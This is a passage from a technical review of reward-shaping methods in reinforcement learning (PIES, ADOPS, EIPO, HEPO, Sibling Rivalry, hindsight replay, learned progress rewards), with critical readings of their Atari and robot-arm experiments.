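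In the small grid, PIES found the best policy with bad advice and learned slightly faster with good advice. In the larger grid and on cart-pole, where Behboudian and colleagues tested only good advice, it clearly beat learning without advice. However, they tuned C separately, and in the small grid the best value was 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A designer may have to choose C without knowing how good the advice is, and a large C prolongs the harm from bad advice because it fades the advice slowly.

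PIES can also fail when the agent still needs the proxy. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, agents usually train with a novelty bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the PIES schedule to reduce the weight of that bonus to zero by halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but got rapidly worse as the halfway point approached and never recovered.

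They also tried methods that add the bonus and subtract it again later in the same episode. One of these subtracts all the bonuses at the end. To cancel a discounted total U, the final penalty has to be U/γᴺ⁻¹, where N is the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the penalty is about 23,000 times U. The agent trained this way never received any true reward. A version that subtracts each bonus one step later did better, but still worse than the plain novelty bonus.

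Forbes and colleagues' own method, ADOPS, adjusts the bonus h only when it would reverse how an action compares with the policy's average under the true reward. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the true reward (V_r and Q_r) and the bonus (V_h). Counting both rewards, an action is worth Q_r + h + γV_h(s′), and the policy's average is V_r + V_h.

- If the action is worse than average on true reward, but the bonus would make it average or better overall, ADOPS cuts the bonus until the action is just below average.
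- If the action is at least average on true reward, but would fall below average overall, ADOPS raises the bonus until it no longer does.
- In all other cases, the bonus stays as it is.

The total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does, which is impossible with a potential, and the agent can keep receiving it indefinitely. Before the agent has found any true reward, its estimates Q_r and V_r are all close to zero, so an unusually novel action keeps its advantage and exploration continues.

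The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policies assumes that value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that could be improved by changing one action in one state. Estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases the correction in gradually. It scored highest of all the methods and beat the plain novelty bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). All three ADOPS variants beat the PIES schedule and the methods that subtract the bonus later.

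### Potentials learned from a vision-language model

Shaping still requires someone to supply a potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained one from the judgements of a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They gave the model a one-line description of a robot's task and pairs of camera images from training, and asked which image was closer to the goal. A second model learned a score from these answers. They mapped the score to the range from 0 to 0.9, so that it stayed below the reward of 1 for success, and used it as the potential, setting the potential to zero in terminal states. Whenever the score changed, they recalculated both terms of every stored bonus.

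The vision-language models were small enough to run on one graphics card, and their answers were often wrong. On seven tasks with simulated robot arms, accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%. Always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time.

Even so, shaping improved on the sparse true reward in all seven tasks, though only slightly in the two where the answers were no better than chance. On a button-pressing task, where the answers were 59% accurate, the agent learned faster than with a hand-designed dense reward. Adding a learned score directly to the true reward worked about as well as shaping on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others, including button-pressing.

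To isolate the effect of wrong answers, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model on a door-opening task with one whose accuracy they could set. When accuracy was above chance, at 60% or more, the agent learned faster as accuracy rose. At 0%, the potential rewarded the agent for avoiding the goal, and early progress tended to be slower than with no shaping. The agent still learned to open the door and eventually did better than the unshaped agents, perhaps because even bad guidance made it explore more. In this experiment, errors in the proxy slowed learning but did not carry over into the final policy.

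### When training breaks the assumptions

The theorem concerns which policies are best, but a real agent has to find them from limited data. With a weight of 1,000 on the road's potential, the straight ride has a shaped return of 5,000.656 and the loop has 5,000. The straight ride is still better, but an error of 0.02% in the estimated values can hide the difference. An agent that stops training early, or gets stuck on a policy that is better only than similar policies, can end up with a policy that reflects the potential more than the task.

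Neural networks add to the problem because they share parameters between states. They can't simply store an offset of Φ(s) for each state as a table does, so Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds exactly. When the potential changes, the correct shaped values change in every affected state, and the network has to relearn them. As Bahrpeyma notes, the theorem for changing potentials doesn't cover how these changes affect training.

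The guarantee can also fail if the training code alters rewards before the agent learns from them. Suppose the rider on the five-step road may also stand still, which earns a bonus of 0.5 per step and 5 in total. Riding straight home is better, at 5.656. Now suppose the code clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a common step in training on Atari games. Each step home then earns 1, including the last, where clipping removes the true reward. Riding home is now worth only 4.095, less than the 5 from standing still, so the best policy is to stand still.

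Normalizing rewards can cause a similar problem that is harder to notice. Dividing all rewards by a constant is harmless, but many programs divide by a running estimate of how much the rewards vary. If that estimate changes between two steps, the potential added at one step no longer cancels the potential subtracted at the next. Subtracting a running average from every reward shifts each step's reward by roughly the same amount, which makes longer episodes more or less attractive regardless of the task.

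## Atari games and simulated robots: constraining the blend by its true return

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy by restricting the form of the bonus. Another approach allows any bonus but requires the agent to earn at least as much true return as a reference policy. Whenever the agent falls short, the training algorithm raises the weight on the true reward. A group at MIT tried this on Atari games in 2022, and later on simulated robots with a different reference policy.

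### A bonus for unfamiliar screens

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a novelty bonus from two neural networks that each turn a game screen into a list of numbers. The first has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but always the same for a given screen. The second learns to predict those outputs from the screens the agent visits, and its squared error is the bonus. As *HAC Explore* (2021) explains, the error tends to be lower in states the agent has seen often, so a large error indicates a new state.

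With this bonus, an agent beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Burda and colleagues believed it was the first to do so.

The bonus shrinks as screens become familiar. If it shrank to zero everywhere, the blend would become the true reward, with no bias from the proxy. But in some environments, like the maze whose markers moved every episode, the agent keeps encountering something new, so the bonus never disappears. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents trained with this bonus tend to seek out danger, which Forbes and colleagues cite as "dancing with skulls".

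### No weight suits every game

Chen and colleagues used this bonus as the proxy reward in 61 Atari games, with the game score as the true reward. They trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

The probability of improvement is how often a run of one method scores higher than a run of another on the same game, averaged over games, with ties counting as half. Two equally good methods get 0.5. A fixed blend of score and bonus got 0.49 against training on the score alone, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.52.

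This average hides large effects in both directions. The bonus raised the mean score from 0.2 to 2,280 in *Montezuma's Revenge* but lowered it from 13,416 to 3,972 in *James Bond*.

A different weight for each game might have fixed this, so Chen and colleagues tried five weights on each of six games. They chose weights that made the bonus range from much smaller than the score to much larger. The two rewards were about equal at a weight of 5 in *Venture* and 388 in *Enduro*, so the same λ can balance them very differently in different games.

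Even after this adjustment, no setting improved results consistently. Making the two rewards about equal helped a lot in *James Bond* but hurt in *Yars' Revenge*. A designer also could not have guessed the best setting from the game. *James Bond* has a reputation for needing little exploration, yet a large bonus worked better there than a very small one.

Chen and colleagues also tested two alternatives to a fixed weight. The decay baseline reduces the bonus linearly during training. The decoupled baseline trains one policy on the true reward and a second on the blend, with a penalty on the second for differing from the first. The penalty keeps the two policies similar but doesn't require the second to earn any particular true return.

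### Turning the constraint into a weight

Their own method does make that requirement. They called it extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), after the usual names for the two rewards in research on exploration. It starts from the problem

maximize J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) = J*,

where J* is the highest true return any policy can earn. A policy that satisfies this has no proxy bias by definition. The proxy can only choose among policies that are already tied for best.

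Nobody knows J* in advance, since finding it means solving the task. EIPO therefore trains a second policy, the reference policy π_J, on the true reward alone and uses that policy's current true return in place of J*.

The usual way to handle such a constraint is with a Lagrange multiplier. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general recipe for an agent that has to keep some cost below a limit. Subtract the multiplier times the excess cost from the return, then alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier. The multiplier tends to rise while the agent exceeds the limit and fall while it stays below. In EIPO, the cost is the shortfall in true return:

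L(π, α) = J(π) + H(π) + α[J(π) − J(π_J)], with α ≥ 0.

The policy π is trained to make L large, and α moves to make it small. The last term, αJ(π_J), doesn't depend on π, so for any given α the policy simply maximizes (1 + α)J(π) + H(π). It trains on the reward

(1 + α)r + h.

Dividing by 1 + α shows that this is the blend r + λh with λ = 1/(1 + α). The multiplier follows the gradient of L downhill, with step size β:

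α ← α − β[J(π) − J(π_J)].

If π earns less true return than the reference policy, the bracket is negative, so α rises and the proxy gets less weight. The reverse happens if π earns more.

On the five-step road, the rider who trains on r + h shuttles back and forth one step short of the goal. Riding straight to the goal becomes better once λ drops below 0.268, which requires α to exceed 2.74. Suppose the reference policy already rides straight to the goal, and α starts at 0.5 with β = 0.005, the values EIPO used. Each update then adds 0.005 × 0.656, or about 0.0033, to α. If π fully adapts to each change in α, it switches to the straight ride after about 680 updates. The two true returns are then equal, and α stops changing.

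The constraint only requires π to match the reference policy's true return. If neither policy has found the goal, both true returns are zero, so α never rises and π keeps shuttling.

### Sharing data between two policies

Measuring J(π) − J(π_J) directly would take fresh games from both policies at every update. EIPO uses an identity instead. Let V_J be the value function of the reference policy under the true reward. Then

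J(π) − J(π_J) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + γV_J(sₜ₊₁) − V_J(sₜ)) ],

where the average is over games that π plays. The V_J terms cancel in the same way as potentials do, which leaves the true return of π minus V_J(s₀), and V_J(s₀) is on average J(π_J). Each term in the sum estimates an advantage, namely how much better the action did than the reference policy would have done on average. In effect, π receives r + h + α times this advantage at every step, so the constraint also gives it dense feedback.

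The identity requires games played by π, but EIPO uses games played by the other policy and weights each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. This estimate is reliable only while the two policies behave similarly, so EIPO stops rewarding changes that push the ratio outside the range 0.9 to 1.1.

Training alternates between two stages. In one, the reference policy plays and π learns from the reference policy's games. In the other, π plays and the reference policy learns from π's games, including any rewards that the bonus helped π find. EIPO switches stages when its objective stops improving, because switching after every update worked worse, perhaps because each policy got too little training. It adjusts α only at the end of a stage that trained π.

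In the maze with the moving markers, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, which gave the bonus more influence. α then levelled off as the agent began to find the true reward, and rose after about a million steps. The agent earned more true reward than one trained on the fixed blend, and slightly more than one trained on the true reward alone. The agent trained on the true reward alone may never have reached the goal in some runs.

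### What the constraint achieved on Atari

EIPO's probability of improvement was 0.65 (interval 0.62 to 0.67) over training on the true reward alone and 0.59 over the decay baseline. The decoupled baseline was no more likely than an ordinary fixed blend to improve on training with the true reward alone, so keeping the two policies similar does not explain EIPO's gain.

In most games the multiplier α rose over time, which reduced the bonus's relative weight roughly as a decay schedule does, but in some it fell. In *Carnival*, a fall in α near the end of training coincided with a jump in the score. A decay schedule fixed in advance would have reduced the bonus just when the agent benefited from more of it.

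The table gives mean scores for six games. For the last four columns, the training code also normalized the true reward by dividing it by a running measure of how much it varied.

| Game | True reward only | Fixed blend | Fixed blend, normalized | Decay | Decoupled | EIPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 0 | 2,485 |
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 14,996 | 15,352 |
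| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 42,300 | 50,798 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,439 | 1,146 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 9,965 | 4,929 |
| *Crazy Climber* | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 140,334 | 138,957 | 137,036 |

Chen and colleagues present *James Bond* as a game where EIPO removes the harm from the bonus, but normalizing the true reward removed nearly all of that harm without the constraint. Comparing EIPO with decaying the bonus is a fairer test of the constraint, because both methods normalized the true reward.

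Chen and colleagues also write that EIPO matches or beats training on true reward alone in every game. Its mean score was lower in about a dozen, including *Gopher* and *Crazy Climber*, though some of the gaps are small enough to be noise. The constraint should prevent such losses, but EIPO enforces it only approximately, and the reference policy it is measured against shares its data and part of its network.

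Chen and colleagues divided each method's score by the score from training on true reward alone. On the 30 games where the plain bonus helped, EIPO had the highest average of any method, 436, but almost all of that comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the divisor is 0.2. EIPO's median was 1.13, compared with 1.22 for the plain fixed blend. So EIPO typically did slightly worse than the fixed blend on these games, but it gained more on the games where the bonus was harmful.

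EIPO's gains were less consistent with a second bonus, ICM, which Chen and colleagues tested on six games without retuning α or β. In *Kaboom!*, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent loses a life, so ICM rewards the agent for dying. EIPO reduced the resulting harm. In *Enduro*, EIPO did poorly because it could not switch the bonus off completely, since the bonus's relative weight, 1/(1 + α), gets close to zero only if α becomes very large.

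### A stronger reference policy for robots

A policy trained on the true reward alone is a weak standard when that reward is so sparse that the policy learns almost nothing. π then satisfies the constraint easily, α falls to zero, and the agent trains on the fixed blend r + h.

Robot tasks are often like this. Engineers have put a lot of work into dense rewards for them, and an agent trained on such a proxy usually does much better at the task than one trained on the true reward. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, therefore replaced the reference policy with π_H, which trains on the proxy alone:

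maximize J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H).

Their method, heuristic-enhanced policy optimization (HEPO), trains π on (1 + α)r + h, as EIPO does. Each round goes as follows:

1. π and π_H each collect half of the episodes, so HEPO needs no more data than ordinary PPO.
2. The algorithm estimates every action's advantage twice, once for the true reward (A_r) and once for the proxy (A_h).
3. π learns from all the episodes, using (1 + α)A_r + A_h.
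4. π_H learns from the same episodes, using A_h alone.
5. α falls if π is ahead of π_H on true return, and rises if it is behind.

For the last step, HEPO estimates the gap twice, once from π's episodes with π_H's advantages and once from π_H's episodes with π's advantages, and averages the two. Single estimates were too erratic, so it uses the median of the last eight. HEPO drops EIPO's stages and switching rule.

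Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated tasks, nine from the Isaac Gym benchmark and 20 that require two robot hands. They used the proxy rewards that came with the benchmarks. The true reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise in 24 of the tasks, and a dense measure such as progress towards a target in the other five, which involve walking robots and helicopters.

HEPO's probability of improvement over the proxy alone was 62%, and the interval excluded 50%. No other method beat the proxy alone. A fixed blend with λ = 1 did slightly worse than the proxy. EIPO and heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, which fades the proxy out, did better than the true reward alone, but potential-based shaping did not.

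The proxy was a strong baseline partly because it often contained the true reward. In the running task for Ant, a four-legged robot, the true reward is progress towards a target. The proxy is that same progress, plus bonuses for staying alive, staying upright and facing the right way, minus penalties for effort. An agent trained on the proxy alone was therefore already training on a blend, and adding the true reward only doubled the weight on progress.

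### Rewards written by twelve students

To test HEPO with less polished proxies, Lee and colleagues recruited twelve graduate students with varying experience in machine learning and robotics. The students had a short time to write a reward for training a robot arm to open a cabinet drawer. They could train a policy, watch videos of it, and revise the reward. Half used HEPO while revising and half used PPO, so that the rewards would not all suit one algorithm. The researchers then trained both algorithms on all twelve final rewards.

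Some of the rewards had serious errors. Two had the wrong sign on the distance term, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. In others, the terms had quite different weights from those in the benchmark's reward.

Lee and colleagues scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and PPO with the benchmark's own reward scores 1. They averaged the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of outliers. HEPO scored 0.94, and PPO on the students' rewards scored 0.44. HEPO was clearly better on nine of the twelve rewards. Shaping and heuristic-guided reinforcement learning both scored 0.00.

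This supports the claim that HEPO tolerates bad proxies, but the comparison favours HEPO because it received both the true reward and the student's, while PPO received only the student's. The reported results include no agent trained on a fixed blend of the two rewards, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the constraint rather than from adding the true reward.

HEPO raised the results overall, but the proxy's quality still mattered. Across the twelve rewards the students wrote, HEPO's score had a correlation of 0.9 with the score from the proxy alone.

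### Which parts of HEPO matter

Lee and colleagues varied HEPO's design on three tasks: Ant, the cabinet, and a robot hand that turns an object. When they trained the reference policy on the true reward, as in EIPO, performance dropped notably, sometimes below that of training on the proxy alone. When the two policies took turns collecting data instead of each supplying half, performance fell behind in mid-training and didn't catch up. Lee and colleagues suspect that episodes from one policy differ too much from what the other would do. They also varied the weight on the proxy, and found that HEPO worked well over a wide range of weights, while the fixed blend was sensitive to the choice.

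On *Montezuma's Revenge* with the novelty bonus, HEPO beat EIPO. It used a fifth of the 2 billion frames that Burda and colleagues' agent took to reach the same performance. This fits the argument for changing the reference policy, since an agent trained on the true reward alone scores about zero in that game and so is not a useful reference.

There is a complication, which follows from the definitions. Let π_B be the best policy for the fixed blend r + h, and let π_H be the best policy for the proxy. Then

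J(π_B) + H(π_B) ≥ J(π_H) + H(π_H), and H(π_H) ≥ H(π_B),

so J(π_B) ≥ J(π_H). The best policy for the blend always satisfies HEPO's constraint. If training ran to completion, α would have no reason to stay above zero, and HEPO would end with the same policy as the fixed blend, including all of its proxy bias.

On the five-step road, the best policy for the proxy shuttles forever and earns a true return of zero. HEPO's constraint is then J(π) ≥ 0, which every policy satisfies, so it would allow shuttling. EIPO's constraint would rule it out if the reference policy had found the goal.

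HEPO's advantage must therefore arise before training is complete. While both policies are still learning, π can fall behind π_H on the true reward, and the multiplier then corrects it. π also learns from episodes collected by a policy that the dense proxy has already made fairly competent. The test with EIPO's reference policy doesn't separate these two explanations, because changing the reference also changes which policy collects half of the data.

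### Policy invariance or policy improvement

Lee and colleagues present HEPO as an alternative to methods that aim for policy invariance, meaning that adding the proxy leaves the best policies unchanged. Most theoretical work on proxies since Ng, Harada and Russell has had this goal. Lee and colleagues argue that it is the wrong one, because an engineer has limited training data and wants a policy that does better than the one the proxy already provides. In the conference abstract of *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, they accept that invariance ensures convergence to the best policy, but object that "it doesn't guarantee better performance than policies trained with biased heuristics" when data is limited.

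Their objection is correct about the theorem, and *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (October 2026) gives it some practical support. The paper studies a trading game whose exact solution is known, so the shaping could use the ideal potential, V*. Five PPO agents trained with this shaping and five without it, in matched pairs. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and the shaped agent did better in only three of the five pairs. Shaping also made the reward at each step vary about 75% more. With five pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, but it does show that an ideal potential doesn't reliably lead PPO to the best policy.

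Lee and colleagues' own evidence against invariance is weaker. They conclude from their shaping baseline that the guarantee "rarely holds in practice", but an agent can learn badly and miss the best policy even when shaping hasn't changed which policy is best.

The baseline was also a poor example of shaping. It used the raw proxy as the potential, so the agent received r plus γhₜ₊₁ − hₜ. A potential should measure how good the robot's situation is, but many of these proxies measure what it is doing at the moment. The Ant's proxy is high when the robot runs fast, so using it as a potential rewards speeding up and penalizes slowing down. When the robot runs steadily with h = c, the shaping term is γc − c, a small penalty of 0.01c at γ = 0.99.

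Several of the proxies also include a penalty for effort, which depends on the action. The guarantee therefore holds only if the agent adds the potential back before comparing actions. The formula omits this step, so an action that earns more immediate proxy reward looks worse by exactly the extra amount.

Even a sensible potential needs adjusting to the task. Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper shows that when potentials are positive, the bonus for a step in the right direction is negative unless the potential grows by more than a fraction (1 − γ)/γ of its current value. At γ = 0.99 this is about 1% per step, and a robot that acts many times a second may improve by less. They fix this by using an exponential of the potential. With their base of 32 and a potential scaled from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.003 in the original potential is enough to make the bonus positive from any state.

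The potential's offset also affects learning. Müller and Kudenko gave a cart-pole agent a potential based on the pole's angle. The agent learned faster than without shaping when the potential was left as it was or shifted upwards, but it scored close to zero when the potential was shifted downwards, probably because dropping the pole then earned a large bonus. Results from a single untuned potential are therefore weak evidence about shaping in general.

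A fairer test would set each state's potential to the true return that π_H earns from that state. HEPO already estimates this return to update α.

The two goals are also compatible, since the best version of ADOPS aims for invariance and still beat the plain novelty bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Forbes and colleagues criticize EIPO for lacking a proof that the best policies stay the same and for needing additional networks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the same limits in HEPO. It isn't guaranteed to converge to the best policy, and they suggest adding such a guarantee in future work.

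The missing guarantee matters more when nobody has checked the proxy carefully. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines reward functions written by a language model and treats them as having no guarantee of invariance. It warns mainly about bonuses that repeat at every step, because these can make it worthwhile to prolong the episode. A one-time bonus avoids this but can still change which behaviour is best. HEPO's constraint does not protect against a repeating bonus if the policy trained on the proxy also prolongs the episode, as the shuttle does.

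Training a second policy also takes memory. This hardly matters for a robot controller, because the networks are small, but Lee and colleagues expect the extra memory to hinder HEPO's use with large language models. They propose looking for a version that needs only one policy.

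## Robot arms rewarded for getting closer to the goal

Some of the rewards that students wrote for HEPO's cabinet task included the distance between the arm and the cabinet. Distance is the usual dense reward in manipulation, where a robot grasps or moves objects, because it takes designers almost no extra work. The true reward typically checks whether an object is within a few centimetres of its target, so the program already computes the distance.

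Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, write the simplest combination as one score for the state s in which an episode ends:

1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and −d(s, g) otherwise.

Here g is the goal, d is the distance and δ is the tolerance for success. Any success scores higher than any failure, and a near miss scores higher than a distant one. Stopping just short of the goal earns a small penalty, so a robot that can reach the goal reliably scores higher by doing so than by stopping short.

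This can change when success is uncertain. Suppose a robot can safely leave a puck 0.5 units from the target, or try a shot that hits the target half the time and otherwise leaves the puck 3 units away. The shot scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, while playing safe scores −0.5. Playing safe therefore has the higher combined score, although only the shot can earn true reward. Multiplying the distance by a weight below 0.5 would give the shot the higher average score.

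### When getting closer leads to a dead end

A more common problem is that the agent never finds the best policy. If there is a wall between a block and its target, the arm has to move the block away from the target to get around it. A partial detour scores worse than pressing the block against the wall, and only a complete detour scores better. Pressing against the wall is therefore a local optimum. Every similar policy scores worse, so an agent that learns by small improvements stays there. Trott and colleagues trained a PPO agent on the score above in a 10-by-10 maze. It consistently ended up in a corridor near the top and never reached the goal.

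Rewards based on distance can also keep an agent from learning when no obstacle is in the way. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target in the air. When they replaced the success reward with distance-based rewards, the arm learned none of the three tasks. Some agents learned not to touch the box at all. An untrained agent often knocks the box the wrong way, and the resulting penalties can discourage further attempts.

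Andrychowicz and colleagues tried penalizing the distance after each step and also rewarding the reduction in distance. These are more alike than they look. If Dₜ is the distance at step t, or its square, the discounted reductions over an endless episode add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

Apart from the constant D₀, this reward is the distance penalty multiplied by 1 − γ, so both rewards have the same best policies. The experiment also removed the success reward, so it shows that these distances were poor substitutes for success but doesn't show that adding them to a success reward would fail.

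### A brick-stacking arm that flipped the brick

A designer can also choose the wrong thing to measure. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps. An agent that received only the success reward learned nothing. Their most detailed reward pays the following at every step:

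| Situation | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |
| First brick more than 3 cm above the table, not stacked | 0.25 + 0.25c₂ |
| Fingers close to the first brick, brick not lifted | 0.125 |
| None of these | 0.125c₁ |

Both c₁ and c₂ have the form 1 − tanh²(w · distance), which is 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. For c₁ the distance is from the fingers to the first brick, and for c₂ it is from the first brick to its place on top of the second.

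The agent slowly learned to grasp when the only proxy was a bonus for grasping. Adding a bonus for reaching the brick helped it learn to grasp faster, but it still didn't learn to stack. It learned the full task only when the reward also included the distances. The trained policies succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

Popov and colleagues describe three failures from earlier versions of the reward. In the first, the arm flipped the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on it. They don't say which point, but if it was on the underside, turning the brick over would raise the point without lifting the brick. In the second, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the third, it held the brick but never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

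Even with the final reward, an agent that isn't yet good at stacking can earn more by holding the brick than by trying to stack it. With n steps left, holding the brick just above its place earns nearly 0.5n, while letting go earns about n if the stack succeeds. If a failed attempt earned nothing, trying would be worthwhile only when it succeeded more than half the time. The best policy still stacks the bricks, but an agent may stop practising before it gets good enough to benefit.

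Popov and colleagues also trained agents without the proxy, by starting episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack bricks. The agents sometimes began a few steps from success, and all of them learned the task from the success reward alone within 1 million steps. When episodes started from ordinary positions, learning with the detailed reward took up to 10 million steps.

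### Two attempts that repel each other

Sibling Rivalry, Trott and colleagues' own method, keeps the distance reward but makes its dead ends less attractive. The agent attempts each task twice with the same policy, start and goal. If one attempt ends at s and its sibling ends at s̄, the first receives

1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and min[0, d(s, s̄) − d(s, g)] otherwise.

The reward still penalizes distance from the goal, but offsets the penalty by the attempt's distance from where its sibling ended, up to a maximum reward of 0. Suppose one attempt stops against a wall, 2 units from the goal, while the other starts to go around the wall and ends 5 units from the goal and 6 from its sibling. On distance from the goal alone, they score −2 and −5, so training favours stopping at the wall. With Sibling Rivalry, the detour scores min[0, 6 − 5] = 0. If it had ended only 4 units from its sibling, it would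 have scored −1.

The algorithm always learns from the attempt that ended further from the goal, but it learns from the closer one only if that attempt succeeded or ended within a distance ε of the other. An unsuccessful attempt that ended closer is likely to show where the distance reward is pulling the policy, and reinforcing that attempt would strengthen the pull.

The proxy fades as the agent improves, without a schedule. By the triangle inequality, d(s, g) − d(s, s̄) is never more than d(s̄, g), so the penalty for failing is at most the sibling's distance from the goal. Once the sibling succeeds, that distance is at most δ, which was 0.15 in the maze. A failure then scores about 0 and a success scores 1, which is almost the same as the true reward. The best policy therefore remains optimal if it succeeds reliably. If even the best policy often fails, both siblings will sometimes fail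 together, and the distance penalties remain.

In the maze, Sibling Rivalry reached the goal in all five runs. It also solved a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot, where a plain distance reward failed. In a third task, the agent had to reproduce a pattern on a 13-by-13 grid by switching pixels on. Early in training, switching on a random pixel usually makes the pattern worse, and agents trained on the distance reward learned never to use the switch. Sibling Rivalry avoided this problem, both here and in *Minecraft*, where agents rewarded for distance stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

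None of these tasks used a robot arm, and Trott and colleagues didn't report results for PPO with the success reward alone. Their comparisons with sparse rewards added a novelty bonus or hindsight relabelling, so the gain over the success reward alone is unknown. The threshold ε also needed tuning, because the agent explored too much and made slow progress when ε was too small, and got stuck as before when it was too large. The range of values that worked shrank as the dead ends became more severe.

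Lingering doesn't pay in the maze tasks. Only the final position counts, and it scores at most 0 unless the agent reaches the goal.

### Treating a miss as a hit on another target

Andrychowicz and colleagues avoid the distance reward altogether. A puck that stops 20 cm to the right of its target is a failure, but the same movements would have been a success if the target had been there. Their method, hindsight experience replay (HER), uses this to create successes from failed episodes:

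1. The agent attempts a goal g and stores every step, with a reward of −1 if the object is away from g and 0 if it is there.
2. The algorithm stores each step again with a different goal, such as the position where the object ended up, and recalculates the reward for that goal.
3. The agent learns from both versions. Its policy takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about one target can help with others.

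This needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen for another purpose, and a success test that works for any goal.

On a puzzle that requires flipping n bits to match a pattern, an ordinary algorithm succeeded only up to n = 13, while HER succeeded up to 50. The algorithm solved none of the three arm tasks with the success reward alone, but adding HER let it solve all three almost perfectly. The best version added four extra goals per step, taken from positions the object reached later in the same episode. Andrychowicz and colleagues then tested the lifting policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with noise in the observations, it succeeded in all five.

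The reward is −1 per step at every position outside the tolerance, so the arm gains nothing by lingering near the goal. Relabelling can still introduce an error when outcomes are random. Suppose a push sends a puck left or right with equal probability. In relabelled episodes that ended on the left, the push always achieves the goal "left", although it actually works only half the time. The episodes stored with their original goals correct this only partly.

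HER also depends on the agent reaching goals similar to the ones it needs. For the lifting task, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) omitted these starts, and HER alone always failed. In Trott and colleagues' maze, an agent trained with HER found the goal in only one of five runs, since it learned little about reaching the far end from practice at reaching nearby places.

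### Progress learned from video

Straight-line distance fails at a wall because it treats the detour as a step backwards. In a video of someone doing the task properly, the detour comes later than the start, so time is a better measure of progress. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a model to look at two frames, u and v, from a successful video of T frames and predict

(v − u)/(T − 1).

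The answer is positive if v comes later and negative if it comes earlier. Training on pairs in both orders teaches the model to recognize backward steps, even though the videos show only successes. Training uses pairs of nearby frames more often, because the model later has to score single steps.

During reinforcement learning, the model compares each camera image with the next, and the agent trains on

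predicted progress + α · success,

where success is 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues set α to ten times the largest progress reward in the first 100 episodes, though results changed little with other values.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark for simulated robot arms, with 100 videos for each task. After 200,000 steps, the agents succeeded almost every time on nine tasks. They also did better on nine tasks than agents trained with Meta-World's own dense reward. However, the researchers report no results for agents trained on the success reward alone, so the experiments don't show how much the learned proxy adds.

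They did run the opposite test, removing the success reward and keeping the proxy. They report partial progress but no successes within 200,000 frames. However, they write this after introducing an extra imitation baseline and may be describing only that baseline, so the test doesn't show whether the learned proxy is enough by itself.

TimeRewarder gives little incentive to linger because it rewards changes in progress. If the model is accurate, a step forward earns x and the step back loses x. At γ = 0.99, repeating this forever earns x/(1 + γ), about half the reward for one forward step, while success earns ten times the largest step reward seen early in training. Model errors could be more harmful. If the model mistakenly gave standing still a tenth of the largest step reward, those rewards would add up to as much as the success reward over a very long episode.

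Estimating progress from a single image causes another problem. An arm may pass the same point while reaching into a drawer and again while withdrawing. If those moments are four steps and one step from the end, the model predicts the average, 2.5, for both and may misjudge the progress between them. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model several recent frames instead.

### Rewarding the level of progress

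The potentials that Müller and Kudenko trained from a vision-language model's answers also reward changes in progress. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead reward the level of progress, using a vision-language model that they fine-tuned on about 27,000 robot episodes to score progress from 0 to 1. The episodes included simulated collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects. On test episodes, the model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.230 for the best existing model they tried.

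The robot in their simulations chooses five actions at a time, and after each group it receives

success + (5/T) · progress,

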